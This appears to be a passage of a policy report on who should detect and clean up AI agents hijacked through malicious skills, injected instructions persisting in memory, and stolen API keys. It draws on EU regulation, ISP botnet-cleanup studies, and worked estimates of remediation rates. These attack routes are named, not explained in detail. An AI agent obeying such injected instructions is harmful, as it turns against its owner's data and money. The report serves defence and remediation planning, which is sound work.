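Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of products with digital elements, has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents affecting the products' security. The rules also cover products already on sale. Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them what they can do.

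The duty to inform users could matter more for a cleanup than the duty to report to the authorities. ClawHub does not seem to warn people who installed a malicious skill, but a commercial marketplace run as part of an agent product might now have to, if the authorities treat the spread of such skills as a severe incident. The regulation's definition of a vulnerability is also broad enough to include a weakness to injected instructions. It is unclear how regulators will apply it to this weakness, which every current model has to some degree and no update fully removes.

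Most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. From then on, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Where appropriate, they must install security updates automatically by default and give users a simple way to opt out. These rules generally apply to a product sold before that date only if the manufacturer substantially changes it.

Whether an agent is covered depends on who supplies it and how:

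| Software | Covered by the Cyber Resilience Act? |
|---|---|
| Agent program that a company supplies as part of its business | Yes |
| Free, open-source agent that nobody supplies commercially | No; an organisation that supports such software for commercial use has lighter duties |
| AI company's app for a phone or computer, with the agent on the company's servers | Yes, including server functions that the app needs |
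| Agent that people use only through a website | Generally not |
| Skill that a hobbyist gives away | No |
| Model that another maker's agent calls over the internet | Not as part of that agent |

The regulation therefore gives the least protection to the agents that are hardest to repair. A free self-hosted agent that uses skills written by strangers may have no manufacturer with a duty to update it, while a large company's app has one. The agent's owner is not a manufacturer either, and the regulation does not require people to install updates.

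National authorities will enforce these duties. In Germany, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* would add a part on such products to the BSI Act, including rules on market surveillance. The regulation gives the authorities power over manufacturers and products. A manufacturer's duty to close a flaw does not authorise it to go through an owner's saved mail. If an attacker's sentence remains in an agent's memory after the flaw is closed, only the owner, or someone acting with the owner's prior consent or under one of the police powers, may remove it.

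## Who pays for cleanup and who has reason to do it

Someone with permission to clean up a machine may still have no reason to pay for it. The owner of an infected camera usually notices nothing, because the camera still works. The websites it attacks suffer the damage but can't repair the camera. The ISP can contact the owner, but then has to pay staff to answer the owner's calls. Economists call such damage an externality, a cost that people's choices impose on others. *Security Economics and European Policy*, by Anderson, Böhme and colleagues, summarizes their 2008 advice to the EU's network security agency. It compares the owners of infected PCs to a factory whose smoke harms people downwind.

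A cleanup costs little, but an ISP also makes little profit on each household. Clayton's *Might Governments Clean-up Malware?* (2010) cites an industry estimate that a support call costs $50 and that the yearly profit on a customer is $60. One call about malware could therefore use up most of a year's profit from that customer.

Kraft (2010), in *WTF?*, a presentation for the German ISP 1&1, listed the costs of bots to ISPs as spam filters, extra traffic, attacks on the ISP's own servers, and blacklists, which lead other companies to refuse mail from the ISP's addresses. He was trying to persuade other ISPs to join Germany's advisory centre. He reported that they mainly objected to being responsible for infections when other companies, such as banks, gained more from clean PCs. He answered that the centre's shared call centre would relieve each ISP of the support costs.

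ISPs in Japan gave similar reasons in the survey that also covered their experience with NOTICE. Sombatruang, Caulfield and colleagues (2022), in *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT*, report that 44% of the 27 ISPs lacked skilled staff to secure customers' devices, 44% had trouble convincing their executives, and 37% lacked money. One large ISP said executives could see that fighting spam saved money by reducing complaints, but saw no such benefit in securing cameras and routers. None of the ISPs wanted to pass the cost on to customers. Of the device owners surveyed, 69% would pay something for monitoring and warnings, on average 635 yen a month, but ISPs said these amounts would not cover the cost.

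EDICT, a system for tracing which device in a home is sending malicious traffic, met the same resistance. The project's 2016 slides, published by the internet research group CAIDA, report that the main objections were economic, not technical.

### Large differences under the same rules

Infection rates differ widely among ISPs in the same country, so these costs alone don't determine how much cleanup an ISP does. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) studied 138 million internet addresses that contacted a spam trap between 2005 and 2008, and matched them to 200 ISPs in 40 countries. In the United States and Germany, among other countries, ISPs of similar size differed at least tenfold in the number of infected addresses.

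The differences also lasted, as 28 of the 50 ISPs with the most infected addresses per subscriber were on that list in all four years. An ISP's average revenue per customer made no difference. In the spam data, large ISPs did slightly better per subscriber than small ones, although Anderson and colleagues had argued that large ISPs could neglect security because they are too big for others to block.

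The tenfold gap may be an overestimate, because some ISPs change customers' addresses more often than others. Van Eeten and colleagues checked their results against spam volume and daily counts, and the patterns held. But the later European evaluation, which used data from several botnets, found that ISPs within most countries had fairly similar rates.

A Dutch comparison avoids most of the address problem, because Dutch customers kept the same IP address for a year or longer. The Internet Governance Project reported that three large Dutch ISPs differed by up to a factor of three in infections per subscriber between January 2009 and June 2010. The ISPs worked under the same rules and thought their customers were much alike. They attributed the gap to how they handled infections. The best one had software that collected reports, removed false alarms, and contacted and quarantined customers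 automatically. Such a system is expensive to set up but makes each additional case cheap to handle. This explanation comes from the companies themselves and rests on three cases, but it shows how an ISP could decide that cleanup was worth doing without any change in the law.

### Cheaper measures than quarantine

In trials by Çetin and colleagues, quarantine removed most of the Mirai infections that would otherwise have remained, but it is costly and difficult to extend to many customers. Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for other measures that work in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (2021). They used darknet data to track Mirai infections at 342 ISPs in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020. They tested whether infections were lower at ISPs where fewer devices could be reached through the ports Mirai used, and at ISPs that had reduced other kinds of malware.

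Closing ports had no significant effect after the researchers accounted for the ISP's size, country and earlier infections. They suspect that newer versions of Mirai switched to other ports, and they caution that infections might have been higher if the ports had stayed open. At one Japanese ISP, infections and reachable Telnet devices fell almost together after a warning from NICT in November 2017, so blocking a port may still help against a particular outbreak.

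General cleanup looked more useful. The quarter of ISPs that had reduced other IoT malware most had Mirai rates at least 48% lower than the quarter that had reduced it least. For PC malware the difference was at least 29%. But ISPs varied very widely in how much they had reduced malware. In the same model, an ISP that reduced either kind by an extra 10% would have only about 1% fewer Mirai infections.

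The study cannot show that the ISPs' efforts caused the difference. Noroozian and colleagues had no record of what any ISP did, so they inferred effort from falling infection counts, which also depend on what customers did. An ISP whose customers replace old equipment sooner would look like one with a good abuse team. Still, the result fits the Dutch explanation, because an ISP that already has a system for contacting infected customers can use it for another kind of malware at little extra cost.

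### A simulation of 10,000 networks

Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware*, used a simulation to ask which networks should act, and how. They grew an artificial internet of 10,000 networks, each of which served some of the population, carried traffic for others and earned money from that traffic. They gave each network a random share of infected machines, 10% on average, and had it send malicious traffic in proportion. They then compared five policies:

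- Do nothing.
- Clean up customers' machines, which cuts the malicious traffic leaving the network by 20%.
- Filter out 20% of the malicious traffic coming in, either only traffic for the network's own customers or also traffic passing through to other networks.
- Clean up and filter together.
- Blacklist, by dropping all traffic from networks with high infection rates, including legitimate traffic.

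Malicious traffic reaching users fell more when the 20 largest networks acted than when 3,000 randomly chosen networks did. In the spam data, 50 ISPs accounted for over half of the infected addresses worldwide, so a cleanup agreement needs only a few companies.

Cleanup by the 20 largest networks reduced malicious traffic by about 10%. Filtering only their own customers' traffic had about the same effect, but also filtering the traffic that passed through their networks cut malicious traffic 2.7 times as much. That reduction is larger than the 20% each filter removes, presumably because some traffic crosses several large networks and is filtered more than once.

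The simulation also reproduced the externality, since networks that did no cleanup benefited about as much as those that paid for it. Filtering gave the most benefit to the networks that did it, so they had more reason to do it.

Malicious traffic fell by 30% when all 20 networks took part, by 27% when 16 did, and by 21% when 12 did. Hofmeyr and colleagues estimated that large American ISPs make up at least three-quarters of the top group, so the United States, unlike most countries, could achieve much of this reduction alone.

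As a side effect of blacklisting, networks that blocked traffic earned less and grew more slowly than those that accepted it, and malicious traffic rose by about 9% as the simulated internet grew from 5,000 to 13,000 networks.

The simulation is a poor guide to whether a country should filter traffic or clean up infected machines. It measures malicious traffic, not infections, and filtering leaves every machine infected. It also holds the number of infected machines fixed, so it doesn't count the further infections that cleanup would prevent. The researchers themselves doubted that the largest routers could inspect so much traffic. Filtering looks even weaker for agents, because encryption hides most of what they send.

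### Who should pay: four proposals

If all ISPs sign a voluntary code to warn and quarantine infected customers, none of them bears the cost alone or loses customers to a more lenient rival. Anderson and colleagues thought this would not be enough, because ISPs gain little from cleanup and a few bad ones can undo the work of the rest. Hofmeyr and colleagues cite a survey which found that Dutch ISPs reached only about 10% of infected customers. The ISPs said they notified every customer they knew to be infected, but their lists were incomplete. By contrast, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that ISPs warn customers even though they are immune from liability and the warnings cost money, and infers that informal pressure between networks works. The AbuseHUB record partly supports voluntary codes, but the Dutch ISPs may have been unusually willing to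 cooperate.

Clayton proposed that the state pay part of each repair, much as it pays for public health. He assumed that a repair cost $70 and the customer paid $30. A company might accept only about $11 of the remaining $40 from the government, because it could sell antivirus software and new computers to the people it helped. If 1% of computers needed the service each month and half of their owners used it, the government would pay 66 cents per computer per year. Without the extra sales, it would pay the full $40 per repair, or $2.40 per computer per year.

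People might take fewer precautions if the state pays for repairs, so Clayton kept the $30 charge. ISPs might also fear that the repair company would steer their customers to a competitor, so he suggested restricting such marketing in the contract. Germany's centre was a cheaper version of the same idea, with federal funding of at most about 5 euros for each user that ISPs and banks had warned by May 2012.

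Making ISPs pay for all the damage their customers' machines cause would lead to expensive lawsuits over losses that are hard to value. Anderson and colleagues instead suggested a fixed penalty for an ISP that leaves a machine connected too long after a report, perhaps three hours. The main objections are that ISPs would cut off innocent customers to avoid the penalty, and that people could make false reports to get a rival disconnected. To address these, Anderson and colleagues proposed letting any customer reconnect immediately by accepting liability for what the machine does.

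That reply is weak for households because few people can tell whether their laptop is clean, so most would be accepting a risk they cannot judge. It would be even weaker for agents, because most of a detector's alarms may be false.

**Liability for makers.** The same paper recommended that makers certify their connected products as secure by default and be liable if that turned out to be untrue. An ISP that had paid penalties for hijacked televisions could then sue the manufacturer. One industry objection was the cost of formal certification, and Anderson and colleagues replied that makers could certify their own products. In Japan, 70% of the ISPs surveyed wanted makers to do more. But liability for new products would not fix those already in people's homes. Like the EU's product rules, it also would not cover a free agent program that has no commercial maker.

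### When the owner loses money too

A hijacked agent can cost its owner money, which an infected camera rarely does. An attacker who steals the agent's API key can use the AI model at the owner's expense, and one who controls the agent may be able to get into the owner's financial accounts. There appear to be no published measurements of these losses, so what follows is inferred from how AI companies charge and how people have behaved with older devices.

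The Japanese survey gives some reason to expect owners to act, because financial loss was what respondents feared most from insecure devices. But of those who thought their devices had probably not been compromised, 53% gave the lack of suspicious activity on their financial accounts as a reason. An owner who gets a model bill of $600 instead of $20 will investigate, but will see nothing wrong if the agent is quietly copying prices from travel websites. Attackers who want to keep an agent for long have good reason to leave the owner's money alone.

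Password-stealing malware also threatened PC owners' money, yet the manager of Germany's advisory centre reported that most users ignored the warnings about Avalanche. Owners of hijacked agents may also stop too early, because cancelling a key and getting a refund fixes the problem they noticed but not the rest of the hijack.

The companies around an agent have very different reasons to act:

| Company | What a hijacked agent costs it | What acting costs it |
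|---|---|---|
| Model company that charges by use | Refunds, if it grants them; otherwise it earns money from the attacker's use | Lost sales, and complaints after false alarms |
| Model company that charges a fixed monthly price | Computing power for the attacker's use | Complaints after false alarms |
| Hosting firm | Complaints, and blacklisted addresses | Staff time, and rent if the customer leaves |
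| Household's ISP | Very little | Support calls |
| Bank | Refunds, if it has to cover the fraud | Staff time, and blocked payments that were genuine |
| Skill marketplace | Users' trust | Staff time for reviewing skills |

ISPs have even less reason to act on hijacked agents than they had with Mirai, because a hijacked agent doesn't have to flood anyone with traffic. The objection German ISPs raised in 2010 is therefore stronger now, and AI companies and banks would be better suited to fund a national call centre.

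A model company's incentive to catch stolen keys depends on who pays the attacker's bill. If an attacker runs up $500 on a stolen key and the owner has to pay, the company keeps the revenue and gains little by catching the theft early. If the company has to refund the owner, it loses what it spent on computing and has a reason to look for unusual use. Anderson and colleagues made the same point about banks, which may do less to prevent fraud if they can pass the losses on to customers.

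A government could require model companies to cover the cost of fraudulent use above a small fixed amount. Owners would pay up to that amount, so they would still have a reason to protect their keys, as under Clayton's charge for repairs. Some owners would falsely report their own use as theft. The company could check the time, location and content of the requests, but it would have difficulty distinguishing an owner from an attacker working through the owner's own agent.

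Such a rule would not cover agents that use a model on the owner's computer, because there is no bill to refund. If one of these agents sends spam or attacks websites without taking its owner's money, the incentives to clean it up are the same as for an infected camera, and public money may be the only way to pay for the cleanup.

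## A worked estimate for 100,000 hijacked agents

Anyone who has to pay for a cleanup will want to know roughly how many agents it would fix. One multiplication gives an estimate:

extra agents fixed = *N* × *d* × *t* × (*w* − *n*)

*N* is the number of hijacked agents, *d* is the share that defenders detect, and *t* is the share of detected agents that they can trace to an owner. Of the traced agents, *w* is the share fixed within some period, such as two weeks, if defenders act, and *n* is the share that would be fixed in that period anyway.

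The examples below assume 100,000 hijacked agents in one country. *ASTELD* reported only about 15,000 directly exploitable OpenClaw agents worldwide, so most of these hijacks would have to come from malicious skills, injected instructions and stolen keys.

### The ISP case

Suppose an ISP quarantines the customers it can trace, and the hijack behaves like Mirai. The inputs are:

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed? |
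|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Detected | 40% | Assumed |
| Traced to an owner | 90% | Assumed |
| Fixed with quarantine | 92% | Measured, for Mirai |
| Fixed with email only | 77% | Measured, for Mirai |
| Fixed with no warning | 74% (households) or 58% (businesses) | Measured, for Mirai |

The ISP detects 40,000 agents and traces 36,000 of them to an owner. Quarantine raises the share fixed by 18 percentage points over the household baseline, or about 6,500 extra fixes, and by 34 points over the business baseline, or about 12,200. The lower figure is the better estimate because the household rate comes from the randomised trial, while the ISP never quarantined its business customers. The trial's margin of error gives a range of about 1,100 to 11,900 extra fixes.

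Email adds 3 points, or about 1,100 agents, a gain too small for the trial to distinguish from zero.

The 40% detection rate is probably too high, because the ISP in the trial learned of only about a tenth of the visible Mirai bots on a typical day, and hijacked agents give off fewer signals. At 10% detection, quarantine would add about 1,600 fixes.

### A hijack that survives restarts

Few owners will remove a poisoned instruction file by accident, so the natural cleanup rate should be much lower than Mirai's. If it is 10% (assumed) and quarantine still fixes 92%, the gain is 82 percentage points, or about 29,500 agents, which is four and a half times the gain in the Mirai example. But about 60,000 agents would still be hijacked, compared with about 20,000 in the Mirai example, where most of the cleanup happened by itself.

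Both rates in this calculation are doubtful. The 92% was high partly because a restart removes Mirai. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on harder repairs. It covers QSnatch, malware that infects QNAP's network storage drives. QSnatch resembles an agent hijack in that it alters the device's scheduled tasks, blocks updates and steals passwords. QNAP's removal instructions involve 84 actions. A Dutch ISP condensed them into nine steps, which it emailed to 228 infected customers in 2020 and 2021.

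After a week almost 80% of those customers were still infected, and after 180 days about 30% were. The median infection lasted 76 days, compared with one day for Mirai at the same ISP. The researchers also knew when 51 customers they interviewed had been emailed. Of these, 24 had removed QSnatch within two days of the first email. Another 21 needed between two and nine emails, and six needed between 11 and 18.

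The table shows how the estimate changes with the share fixed, keeping 36,000 owners reached and a natural rate of 10%.

| Share fixed | Where the share comes from | Extra agents fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Quarantine for Mirai | 29,500 |
| 73% | Quarantine for mostly PC malware | 22,700 |
| 47% | First email about QSnatch, interviewed customers, within two days | 13,300 |
| 24% | Customers warned about Mirai who took all five steps | 5,000 |
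| 20% | Email about QSnatch, all customers, after a week | 3,600 |

The 47% may be too high for ordinary owners, since 56% of the people interviewed worked in IT. But it may fit self-hosted agents better than the Mirai rates do, because people who install an agent on their own server are also likely to be technical. The 20% is probably too low, because the week began when the infection was first detected, before some customers had been emailed.

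The natural rate could be too high or too low. Conficker's slow decline suggests that it could be well below 10%. Rodríguez and colleagues found no sign that anyone removed QSnatch without a warning. A system change at the ISP had delayed some warning emails at random, and nine of the interviewed customers had been infected for 31 to 241 days when theirs arrived. All nine were clean within two days of the email. But the study covered only customers who received an email, so it may have missed people who removed QSnatch during the delay.

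Windows malware also survives restarts, yet half of the 425 Windows infections in the same study were each seen in the ISP's data on only one day. Antivirus programs may have removed many of them, and the data may have missed others on later days. If agents came with an equally good automatic cleaner and half the hijacks disappeared without other help, quarantine at 92% would add about 15,100 fixes instead of 29,500.

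### The provider case

An AI company can repair the agents on its own servers and knows whose account each one belongs to, so *t* is 100%. A further factor is needed for the share of hijacked agents that run on the company's service. Every other input here is an assumption too:

- 30% of the hijacked agents run on the service.
- The company detects half of them.
- It fixes 95% of those it detects, and 10% would have been fixed anyway.

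The result is 100,000 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.85, or about 12,800 extra agents fixed. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the service | 10% | 4,300 | 90% | 38,300 |
| Share detected | 20% | 5,100 | 80% | 20,400 |
| Share fixed after detection | 70% | 9,000 | 99% | 13,400 |
| Share fixed anyway | 50% | 6,800 | 0% | 14,300 |

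The share of agents on the service matters most, followed by detection. Once a company can make the repair itself, perfecting the repair adds little. Evidence from elsewhere makes the high repair rate at least plausible. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) tracked software versions on a payment network built on Bitcoin. The largest single shifts to a new version came when platforms shipped a release to all their users at once. Public disclosures of security flaws led few operators to update, and the only disclosure that measurably sped up patching did so among operators who were already nearly up to date. However, clearing an attacker's sentence out of an agent's memory is harder than updating vulnerable software.

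Nobody has published what share of consumer agents run on AI companies' servers. Only partial data exist on which models self-hosted agents call. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* gives usage figures for people who connect that agent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In early December 2026 they used 504 models. The most popular, from the Chinese company StepFun, handled 3.03 trillion of 10.5 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or about 29%. DeepSeek's models handled about 28%, and the one OpenAI model in the top ten handled about 1%. The figures leave out people who connect directly to a model company, and heavy users count for more than light ones.

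Suppose the other 70,000 hijacked agents are self-hosted and one model company serves 29% of them, or 20,300. If the company detects half of these and can only warn the owners, and the owners respond like the QSnatch customers who gave interviews, about 3,800 more agents are fixed. That is about 19 fixes per 100 hijacked agents served, compared with about 43 per 100 when the company repairs its own agents directly. A service like OpenRouter might do better than a single model company because requests for all 504 models pass through it, but it would have to examine the text of those requests.

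### When the weakness stays

So far the estimates cover one round of cleanup. If attackers keep hijacking agents through the same weakness, the number settles where monthly fixes equal monthly new hijacks:

steady number of hijacked agents = new hijacks per month / share fixed per month

If we assume 10,000 new hijacks a month and that 10% of hijacked agents are fixed naturally each month, the number of hijacked agents holds steady at 100,000. A single quarantine campaign that fixes 29,500 agents cuts it to about 70,500, but it then starts to climb. Half of the reduction is lost in under seven months, and after a year about 91,700 agents are hijacked.

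Repeating the campaign every month works much better, but how much better depends on which agents the detectors miss.

| Policy | Steady number of hijacked agents |
|---|---|
| No cleanup, or a single campaign | 100,000 |
| Monthly campaign that detects a new random 40% each time | 25,300 |
| Monthly campaign that always misses the same 60% | 64,800 |
| No campaign, but half as many new hijacks | 50,000 |

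The third row is more realistic than the second, because an ISP that can't detect an agent sending stolen files through its owner's Gmail account now won't be able to detect it next month either. In that case, halving the number of new hijacks works better than quarantining people every month, although it takes longer. Without any cleanup, about 64,000 agents would still be hijacked one year after new hijacks had halved.

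The Mozi botnet shows that a botnet can hold steady like this for years. Its infected routers and video recorders pass the malware on directly, without a command server. In late 2023 either the botnet's creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that replaced the malware and stopped its activity. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019, though they used different methods, so the totals are only roughly comparable. *MoZombie* also found Mozi still spreading through the same old flaws.

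Old versions of a program can also stay common long after a fix. Xu and colleagues tracked Ollama for a year, and the most common version overall was the old release 0.1.33. It was still among the top three in each of the last five months.

At the ISP that Çetin and colleagues studied, the number of infected home connections per day fell from about 150 to under 80 by the end of the trial, while Mirai activity in the darknet overall stayed roughly level. Some of the fall may be due to quarantine, which removes the long-lasting infections that make up much of the total on any given day, but the researchers had no comparable ISP without quarantine to test this. Reinfection was also rare among these customers, and it could be much more common among hijacked agents if owners reinstall the same malicious skill.

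### Which results survive different inputs

Rates measured on cameras and storage drives are a poor basis for estimating totals for AI agents. If detection ranges from 10% to 80%, tracing from 50% to 100%, and the gain from acting from 5 to 80 percentage points, the estimate for 100,000 agents ranges from 250 to 64,000. That range is too wide to justify using any single figure from this section in a budget.

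Some conclusions hold anywhere in that range because they follow from the arithmetic. A campaign cannot fix more agents than it detects, so one that detects 40% leaves at least 60,000 agents to natural cleanup, however good its warnings are. It would have to detect 68% to add 50,000 fixes, even with the most optimistic gain of 82 points and the ISP's assumed tracing rate. At any cleanup rate, the steady number of hijacked agents is proportional to the rate of new hijacks, so halving new hijacks eventually halves it.

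The advantage of quarantine over email doesn't depend on the natural rate either, since that rate is subtracted from both. With the Mirai figures, quarantine fixes 15 percentage points more than email, or 5,400 of 36,000 agents. The gap could be quite different in size for agents, but quarantine would probably still do better for agents at home, because it did better in every trial that tested both.

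Other conclusions depend on the Mirai figures. One is that email has no effect, whereas many QSnatch customers acted after their first message. Another is that cleanup achieves more when hijacks rarely disappear on their own. If only 24% of warned owners completed the repair, the gain for a hijack that survives restarts would be about 5,000, less than the 6,500 for Mirai.

The comparison between ISPs and AI companies depends mostly on where the agents run. The ISP case assumed that ISPs could detect 40% of all hijacked agents, so at least 40% would have to be on their networks. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, looked up the networks of 2,500 addresses with exposed agents in February and found that only 20 of the addresses belonged to ISPs. If hijacked agents were distributed the same way, ISPs would have 800 to look for, and quarantine would add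 about 240 fixes instead of 29,500. The true number on home networks must be higher, because internet scans rarely find agents on laptops, but there is no published estimate.

The same lookup placed 74% of the addresses at three hosting companies, DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent. If those companies hosted 74,000 of the hijacked agents and detected 40% of them, they would find 29,600, far more than the ISPs would.

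Under the assumptions above, ISPs would fix about 30 extra agents per 100 hijacked on home connections, and AI companies would fix about 43 extra per 100 hijacked on their own servers. The AI companies would therefore fix more unless home agents outnumbered theirs by more than 1.4 to one. But if they detected only 20% of hijacks, they would fix only 17 extra per 100, and ISPs would fix more if the numbers of agents were equal. A country could largely work out which group would fix more before an outbreak by asking AI companies and hosting firms how many agents they run or host for its residents, which they can count far more easily than hijacks.
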